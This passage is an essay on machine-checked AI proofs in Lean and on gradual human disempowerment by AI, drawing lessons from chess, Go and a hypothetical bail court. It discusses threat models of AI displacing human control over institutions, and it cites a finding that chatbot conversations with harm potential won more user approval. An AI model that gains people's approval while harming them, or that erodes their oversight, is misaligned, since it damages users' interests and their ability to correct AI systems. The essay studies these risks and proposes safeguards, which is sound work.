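Lean is a language for writing proofs in enough detail that a computer can check every step. Lean rejects a proof if any step fails, so an AI can use any method to find one, including guesswork. Lean has had at least one bug that could have let a false proof through, so it helps to check proofs with more than one program. Alpöge released his proof as 17 million lines of Lean. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that independent mathematicians had confirmed every step with several checkers by the next day.

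Mathematicians already rely on machine-checked proofs. OpenAI's model disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a fairly short path of edges connects any two corners of a many-sided shape. Sophie Huiberts writes in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that she has not looked at the proof but believes the result because it has a Lean certificate. Like a Go professional, she is deferring to a machine, but to the one that checked the proof rather than the one that wrote it. Aaronson thinks Lean establishes correctness well beyond the standard journals normally require.

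Lean can only check a proof against the statement it is given, which may not be the one people care about. Under Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is a whole number greater than 2. If someone forgot to exclude zero, an AI could "disprove" the theorem with 0³ + 1³ = 1³. Lean would correctly accept the proof, even though it was about the wrong statement. Yates (2026) therefore argues in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that experts still have work to do after a proof passes.

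Such mismatches do occur. The Xena Project, which the mathematician Kevin Buzzard runs to teach colleagues Lean, found that for about 38 of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem (quoted in theHigherGeometer, 2026). OpenAI had never claimed that it did. In one case, the code proved a corollary that was impressive by itself but weaker than the paper's conjecture, which had been open since 1960. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) explains that people need to run further tests on AI-written Lean code.

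The problem is worse when no person checks the solutions. Left to Solve, a public project, invites people to use their AI agents on 57,410 open problems and lets a proof checker, "not a person", decide whether a solution counts. Number 10's *SP-03* (2026), a critical blog post, reports that many of the accepted proofs addressed the wrong question.

### Importance and understanding

A journal's referees judge whether a proof is correct and whether the result is interesting enough to publish. A proof checker can help only with correctness, because it would accept a valid proof that 7 × 8 = 56 just as it would accept a valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

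Huiberts's discussion of the Hirsch result is a good example of the work that remains for mathematicians. The conjecture matters because the simplex method, a popular method for planning and scheduling, moves from corner to corner of the kind of shape the conjecture describes. She concludes that disproving it has little practical relevance, because the smallest shape in the construction has about 10^(10^19) dimensions and real programs don't follow the edges exactly. She and her colleagues had already shown that slightly shifting the sides of the shape, a trick used in practice, makes the method provably fast. Lean could check all of these proofs, but it wouldn't show how they relate to one another.

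A proof checker does not produce understanding. Reading the Riemann proof at one line every ten seconds, for eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would take about 24 years. Brumfiel (2026) asks in *The math community reacts to an AI-generated solution* whether anyone will ever understand it. For now, the proof gives people little more insight than an engine's win rate would, although they have much better grounds for believing it. Unlike the win rate, the proof contains reasons, and someone may yet find a shorter argument in it.

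Aaronson thinks understanding also has practical value. He expects that if mathematicians understood the ideas in all 372 of OpenAI's results, they could do many new things with those ideas, including some that are useful outside mathematics. He considers this a reason to keep human understanding central, unless people are happy to let AI understand and apply the ideas as well.

Authority over quality has therefore split, which didn't happen in Go. Mathematicians increasingly rely on proof checkers to establish whether a proof is correct, but they still largely decide for themselves whether it matters and whether anyone has understood it.

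### New working habits and disputes over credit

A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total length or cost that joins every point in a network, such as the layout that connects a group of towns with the least cable. On 23 November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a method for finding one in time proportional to the size of the network, without random choices. Researchers had wanted such a method for decades. Aaronson quotes the three as writing that AI generated the main ideas with "minimal human intellectual intervention". They verified the argument, then simplified and clarified it.

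Chess commentators do similar work when they explain a swing in the evaluation bar, but they can't inspect the engine's reasoning or correct its evaluation. Khanna and his colleagues could check the whole argument and improve it. They also stated in their paper what the AI had contributed.

Other mathematicians use AI to check their own work. In *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026), Mitchell Taylor explains how anyone with a subscription to a leading model can verify their papers in Lean. In his introduction to the article, Buzzard says he probably wouldn't have believed this in 2024. He reports in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that he was still writing a Lean version of a modern proof of Fermat's Last Theorem when an Anthropic model finished a Lean version of an older proof.

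Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) like Lean and are generally optimistic about AI, but in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* they oppose calls to translate everything into Lean as quickly as possible. They think a large, coordinated effort could greatly expand what mathematicians discover, but a careless one would probably do lasting damage.

Credit has become harder to assign. In September, OpenAI announced that its model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven with a $1 million prize. The problem is whether the equations for moving fluids can break down and produce infinite speeds. OpenAI's proof showed that they can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, rumours about the proof's origins circulated among mathematicians before the announcement, and OpenAI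 denied all the allegations. In November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, published a stronger result, in which the breakdown needs no outside force.

Lean can't settle a dispute like this, because it checks whether an argument is valid, not where the idea came from. Careful citations would help, but Moshkovitz found the ones in the Unique Games paper "often irrelevant and confusing". In the collection *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Henry Wilton objects that OpenAI named no authors and didn't submit its papers to journals. He also thinks it's unjust that valuable models learned to reason from work that mathematicians had made freely available.

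### How mathematicians describe their work now

After the October release, Fortnow (2026) wrote in *Open No More* that theoretical computer science had advanced more in 24 hours than in the previous three decades, if the proofs held up. Huiberts felt that AI would inevitably reach her field, but still called the results the end of an era. Kalai (2026) noted in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* that many of the new results relate to questions he had posed or studied.

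Most of these people are losing the chance to make discoveries, rather than a contest or a form of self-expression. As djbinder points out, Go professionals can keep playing each other however strong machines become, but a theorem only needs to be proved once. Nicholas Williams, who contributed to the Proofs and Prompts collection, writes that the ability to solve problems no longer seems to distinguish mathematicians, which is sad for those who enjoy solving them. He also insists that the goal must always be human understanding. If he is right, mathematicians have more left to do than Lee Sedol felt he had, because hardly anyone understands the new proofs yet.

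According to Aaronson, a machine has achieved a central ambition of Moshkovitz's career, but she can also feel vindicated, because many colleagues had doubted that the conjecture was true. She still suspects that a more natural proof exists. She can imagine a "heavenly" future for people with creative ideas, because AI could help them check those ideas and carry them out.

Others blame the companies. Wilton compares the release to a tsunami. He argues that open problems are a resource, built up over decades or centuries, that gives mathematicians long-term goals and a way to measure progress. The Association for Human Mathematics condemned OpenAI and said that mathematicians had not asked for the work. Aaronson replies that anyone may try to solve a mathematical problem, and that protecting mathematicians' careers is not a public reason to stop, though he wants mathematicians to press AI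 companies to behave better. His reply answers the objection that mathematicians had not asked for the work, but a field can still lose something valuable when everyone involved had a right to act as they did.

Henry Bradford worries most that bright young people may no longer have enough reason to put in the years of practice needed to contribute to mathematics. Players who took up chess after 1997 could still hope to become world champion, but mathematics students have much less reason to hope that they will solve a famous problem before a machine does.

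The Proofs and Prompts collection records first impressions. Its organisers asked for a "gut feeling", and contributors wrote within days of the October release. Because contributors chose to take part, readers can't tell how common each view is. Contributors also signed without giving their career stage, so readers can't compare students with professors.

Go professionals' openings hardly changed in the first nineteen months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, and Lee's account of the defeat was still changing ten years later. By 5 December 2026, mathematicians had only had fifteen days to absorb the Riemann proof. Applications to doctoral programmes over the next few years, compared with those in neighbouring subjects, would give early evidence of whether Bradford is right to worry.

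## What the cases show about gradual disempowerment

A Go professional who no longer decides what counts as a good move still has a vote, a bank account and the freedom to quit. Under gradual disempowerment, people would also lose influence over the economy, culture and government. Whether chess and Go are a guide to that much larger loss depends on how it would happen.

### Why institutions might stop serving people

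Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that institutions serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and ideas spread only if people repeat them. People also have direct means of control, such as voting and choosing what to buy, but they have more bargaining power when an institution would suffer without their cooperation.

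Suppose a government raises 100 billion a year, 70 billion of it from taxes on people's work. A strike that stops a tenth of that work for a year costs the government 7 billion. If machines later do most of the work and taxes on human work bring in only 10 billion, a strike that stops a tenth of human work for a year costs it 1 billion. Workers still have the right to strike, but the government has much less reason to meet their demands.

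Gradual disempowerment could happen without a hostile AI or a sudden jump in ability, since each company or ministry could have a sensible reason for replacing people. Normally, people can use one institution to correct another, for example by electing a government that taxes companies more heavily. Kulveit and colleagues think this could fail because AI would weaken people's influence over all their institutions at once. Companies that need few workers could lobby for laws that favour automation, and AI-made media could persuade voters to accept those laws.

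Researchers who warn of gradual disempowerment call it an existential risk because people could lose their influence permanently. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes influence on a scale from 0, where people have no meaningful say, to 1, where they have a strong one. A low value at one moment isn't permanent disempowerment if people still have a realistic way to regain influence, so depending on a machine or delegating to it for a time isn't enough to qualify.

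### Criticism of the argument

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that most people could lose influence but doubts that everyone would. It argues that if machines earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. Heads of government and of AI companies would also want to keep their power, and truthful AI advisers could warn them if they were about to lose it. It considers two other outcomes about ten times more likely than all humans losing power to AI that does what people intend: a few people gaining extreme power, and a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, which pursues goals that people did not intend.

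For most people the difference would be small, because a citizen without influence gains little if a few dozen others still have some. But it affects what to do about the risk. If the main danger is a small group of owners, spreading ownership more widely might help more than slowing automation would.

Defenders of the argument reply that owning things protects people less than being needed. Property is secure only while a state enforces it, and someone who loses their savings but can still work is much better off than a pensioner who loses their pension. They also point out that people can keep formal power after losing actual control. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the king's name, although the king no longer decides how to spend it. One objection to this example is that Parliament's side executed one English king in 1649 and another fled in 1688, which looks more like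 a takeover than a gradual loss of power.

The critic also thinks handing decisions to AI could be good for people if the AI serves their interests, since human leaders are often selfish or incompetent, and that people should have time to notice problems and respond if the change is gradual. The students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot didn't notice that they had learned less, which is some reason to doubt that people would notice problems in time. But an exam without the chatbot revealed the loss at once, so people may be able to respond in time if they measure what they are losing.

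Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios like this one leave out resistance. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on the use of AI. He also expects the European Union, China and the United States to diverge because their laws are so different. People could keep their influence in one and lose it in another.

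Resistance doesn't always succeed, however. Jedlička acknowledges that machine-breaking often had only a short-lived effect, and he can imagine people whose incomes depend on AI forming a powerful bloc that defends it. Chess commentators tried to do without engines, but the attempt hardly lasted a year. Most players, though, had little reason to fight engines, because they could carry on playing. Workers who expect to lose their incomes have a much stronger reason to resist.

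*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* also criticises Kulveit and colleagues for assuming that institutions now respond to people well enough that people can correct them. If public debate is already too poor for voters to recognise the problem, remedies that rely on voters will also fail.

### The inference from games

Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on board games, so it could be right even if chess and Go provide no support for it. The inference from games has five steps:

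1. Experts in chess and Go ceded judgment to machines although nobody ordered them to.
2. Competition and convenience drove them to do it, and both operate elsewhere.
3. Humans kept their place in these games because rules and audiences require human players.
4. Most institutions have no such protection.
5. If people cede judgment in those institutions, they will therefore lose more influence than players did.

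The history of both games supports the first step, but deferring to a better judge can be rational. A professional who trusts KataGo over a famous master will usually be right. Sharma, McCain and colleagues accept in *Who's in Charge?* (2026) that neither deference nor the loss of a skill has to be disempowering. A sailor who uses satellite navigation and forgets how to steer by the stars can still go where they want. By their definition, an interaction with AI disempowers people to the extent that it gives them false beliefs, leads them to value judgments that aren't their own, or makes them act against their values.

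By that standard, copying KataGo's openings is a loss for a professional who values originality above winning, but not for one who plays the same moves in order to win.

Deferring to a machine is rational only if its judgment is better, and people often defer without knowing whether it is. Go professionals could see that engines won, but the software company that handed much of its code review to AI had no such evidence.

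People may like deferring to a machine even when it doesn't serve them. Sharma and colleagues examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, using an automated, privacy-preserving method. Severe potential for each of the three kinds of harm appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. In some of the worrying cases, people repeatedly asked for romantic messages to send and seemed to use them word for word. Some later regretted it and made comments like "it wasn't me". In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got more approval than average.

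The study mostly measured potential harm, because the researchers could seldom see what people did after a conversation. They also have an interest in the subject, since two work for Anthropic and two others helped write the gradual disempowerment paper. Still, the ratings suggest that a company could make its chatbot more popular by making it worse for some users.

### Competition without orders

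Competition can lead people to rely on engines even if they would all prefer to play without them. Suppose studying with an engine adds 70 Elo points to a player's rating. If only one of two equal professionals does it, that player's expected score rises from 0.5 to about 0.6 a game. If both do it, each is back at 0.5, but both now spend time memorising openings they may dislike. If one of them then stopped, that player's expected score would fall to about 0.4. In other cases, convenience alone leads people to rely on engines, as it did for the Go students who looked up moves in practice games with no prize.

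But players chose their own goals throughout. Their desire to win didn't come from engines, and Lee Sedol retired when winning could no longer give him what he wanted from Go. Competition limited how players could pursue their goals, which is a smaller loss than having someone else choose those goals for them.

Employees have less freedom of this kind. The developers whose company told them to double their output with AI chose neither the goal nor the means. The comparison with games is also weaker because in many workplaces somebody orders the change. An order can be easier to reverse, since the person who gave it can withdraw it, whereas no single professional player could have ended Go's reliance on engines.

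An organisation could still find it hard to go back. Subramanyam Sahoo argues in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) that institutions will remove human deliberation once they see it as a slow and expensive bottleneck. Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete with human-AI teams, such as the early ones in freestyle chess, before they compete with AI acting alone. If such teams win because they are faster, other people may have to copy them even if the work reflects human values less well.

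Sahoo's claim about institutions is a theory, not a measurement. The evidence for competitive pressure is strong in chess and Go and reasonably good in software. It is much weaker for courts and ministries, which don't compete for customers.

### Protected places

People would keep playing chess even without spectators or rules against engines because they enjoy it, but professionals need sponsors, viewers or public money to make a living. Rules against engines also matter. Wins have almost disappeared from top correspondence chess, which allows engines, but not from tournament chess, which bans them. Correspondence players also have more time to think, but the contrast suggests that human skill would matter much less in tournaments too if players could consult engines.

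Many institutions also have some protection against gradual disempowerment because they reserve roles for people. A judge has to sign a detention order, a licensed doctor has to prescribe certain drugs, and elected representatives have to vote on laws. Professional duty also gives people a personal reason to take care, since a doctor can lose a licence for negligence.

These rules often protect people's roles better than their judgment. People can keep signing documents after they have stopped evaluating them, just as chess commentators kept their jobs after they began following the evaluation bar. Tournament rules are stricter because they require a human to make the move and also ban the machine's advice, but few hospitals would want such a ban if the advice saved lives.

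Anicker suggests that experts can also keep their roles for longer where nobody can measure skill precisely, by stressing the machine's weaknesses and redefining the work around what humans contribute. He thinks poetry and other high art might resist machine takeover permanently. Such resistance could preserve something valuable, but it could also protect experts who are worse than the machine and don't want anyone to find out.

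### Authority over moves and power over one's life

Go players can lose authority over which moves are good without losing power over their own lives. Shin Jin-seo, for example, follows KataGo's evaluations and has won more prize money than any other Korean player. Anicker argues more generally that people can lose power relative to machines while most of them gain money and opportunities.

Chess and Go players kept control of their lives partly because the rest of society had hardly changed. A professional who hated studying with engines could become a teacher or work in an office because employers still needed people. If machines surpassed people in nearly every job, that option would disappear. Nobody in these cases has lived through such a change, so the cases can't show how it would affect people's influence.

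The cases show that experts can hand over judgment quickly and without being forced to. The claim that people would then lose control of governments and companies is the weakest step in the inference, because it rests only on Kulveit and colleagues' reasoning about bargaining power. The cases don't test that reasoning, since chess federations, for example, never stopped needing human players.

### What a model case can support

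Anicker distinguishes a typical case, which resembles most others, from an informative one, which makes a process easy to study. A single bridge collapse can teach engineers how a design fails, but not how many other bridges will fall. Chess is informative in the same way. It shows that experts surpassed by machines can lose authority over quality and still keep their jobs. It also suggests what to look for in other fields, such as whether human corrections still improve the machine's work.

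Anicker expects fields with similar conditions to develop in similar ways, but warns that there is no mechanical way to separate the general pattern from the peculiarities of chess. Four of those peculiarities matter most here.

| Feature of chess and Go | Effect on players | Difference elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Clear scores | Experts could see that engines were better | People may dispute what good work is and defer too early or too late |
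| Low stakes | Trusting a wrong evaluation cost at most a game | A mistake can cost someone their health or freedom |
| Fixed rules | What an engine had learned stayed relevant | Laws, diseases and customers change |
| Human-only competitions | Players had to keep their own skills | Most workplaces allow machine help, and some require it |

These differences don't all point the same way. Clear scores and fixed rules made engines easy to trust, so authority may move to machines more slowly in other fields. Low stakes and human-only competitions limited the damage, so a transfer of authority elsewhere could do more harm. High stakes give people reason both to use a better machine and to check it carefully.

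Chess and Go are hardly independent cases, since both are board games and their best engines have a similar design. Experts in the other fields seem to defer less to machines. Biologists still check AlphaFold2's predictions by experiment, and mathematicians still largely decide which proofs matter. Complete or nearly complete deference may be rarer than the history of chess suggests.

### Four lessons, applied to a court

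People who have watched these changes propose several precautions. In an imaginary court, ten judges each decide 200 bail cases a year. An AI program estimates how likely each defendant is to flee and recommends release or detention. The court has no clear way to score the program, because it learns whether the defendants it released came back for trial but never whether those it detained would have.

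#### Practise without the machine

The court could pick one case in ten at random and have the judge decide it before seeing the program's recommendation. The judge could then read the recommendation and change the decision, so defendants would still benefit from the program. A panel of experienced judges could decide the same cases without the program, to provide a standard for comparison.

Suppose the judges agree with the panel in 80 percent of these cases in the first year and 70 percent in a later one. One judge would fall from 16 cases out of 20 to 14, which could easily be luck. All ten judges together would fall from 160 out of 200 to 140, which would happen by chance about one time in 100. The court could therefore detect a general decline in skill, but could not tell which judges had declined.

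The evidence that people can fail to learn while using AI is good, because it includes randomised experiments with students and programmers. The evidence that experts lose skills they already have is mixed, as the Polish and Norwegian colonoscopy studies show. None of these studies tested whether occasional practice prevents the loss. The strongest reason for occasional practice is that the court could use it to find out whether skills are being lost.

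#### Enforce human-only spaces with real checks

A notice asking judges to make up their minds before seeing the software's recommendation would probably achieve little. The court could instead have the software hide the recommendation until the judge had entered a provisional decision and a reason, though a judge could still ask a chatbot on a phone.

This lesson rests mainly on the Go teacher's account of how cameras curbed cheating in online tournaments, which is weak evidence about judges because their motives differ from those of Go players. But the check would require few resources, and the court could try it in half of its cases and compare the results.

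#### Keep several sources of judgment

An anonymous participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, worries that if people delegate their decisions to the same tools from two leading companies, they will think less critically and the tools' owners will gain influence. This is not a finding of the study, but the collapse in the variety of Go corner patterns shows how quickly experts can converge.

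The court could buy a second program from another company. If each program is wrong in 10 percent of cases and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong in

0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent

of cases. They will disagree in 18 percent, which tells the judges where to look harder. But if the second program makes half of the first one's mistakes, both will be wrong in 5 percent of cases, and the judges will get no warning about any of them.

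Having independent sources therefore matters more than having many programs. In games, different programs have sometimes been independent, but not always. Freestyle chess teams benefited from comparing engines with different known faults, while several strong Go programs shared the weakness that let an amateur beat KataGo. A judge can also be an independent source, but only by forming an opinion before seeing what the programs recommend.

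#### Decide in advance which roles stay human

Keeping humans in a role can do harm. If judges were wrong in 10 percent of 2,000 cases a year and the program in 8 percent, letting judges decide would mean 40 more wrong decisions a year. Some of those would keep in jail people who should have gone home. A critic of the disempowerment argument would say that it is then a mistake not to hand over the decision, and for this part of the job that may be right.

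But somebody also has to decide how bad each kind of mistake is. Let p be the chance that a defendant will flee, and suppose that detaining someone who would have returned is c times as bad as releasing someone who flees. Detention does less expected harm when

p > c / (1 + c)

If wrongly detaining someone is as bad as releasing someone who flees, the court should detain anyone more likely than not to flee. If wrongful detention is five times as bad, it should detain only people whose chance of fleeing is above 5/6, or about 83 percent. A more accurate program would better estimate p, the chance of fleeing, but it wouldn't determine c, how many times as bad wrongful detention is. The court could let the program estimate p while people choose c, hear appeals and keep the power to switch the program off.

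The evidence for deciding this in advance is the weakest of the four. Tournament chess kept its human contest by banning engines, but it already banned outside advice, so nobody had to create a protected role for humans. The main reason to decide early is that the court could keep the legal power to take its decisions back but lose the judges it needs to do so. If the program allowed the court to cut its ten judges to four, and each could still decide only 200 cases a year without it, the four could handle only 800 of the 2,000 cases on their own. Recruiting and training more judges would take years. The court could measure its dependence by switching the program off for one week a year and counting the cases left undecided.
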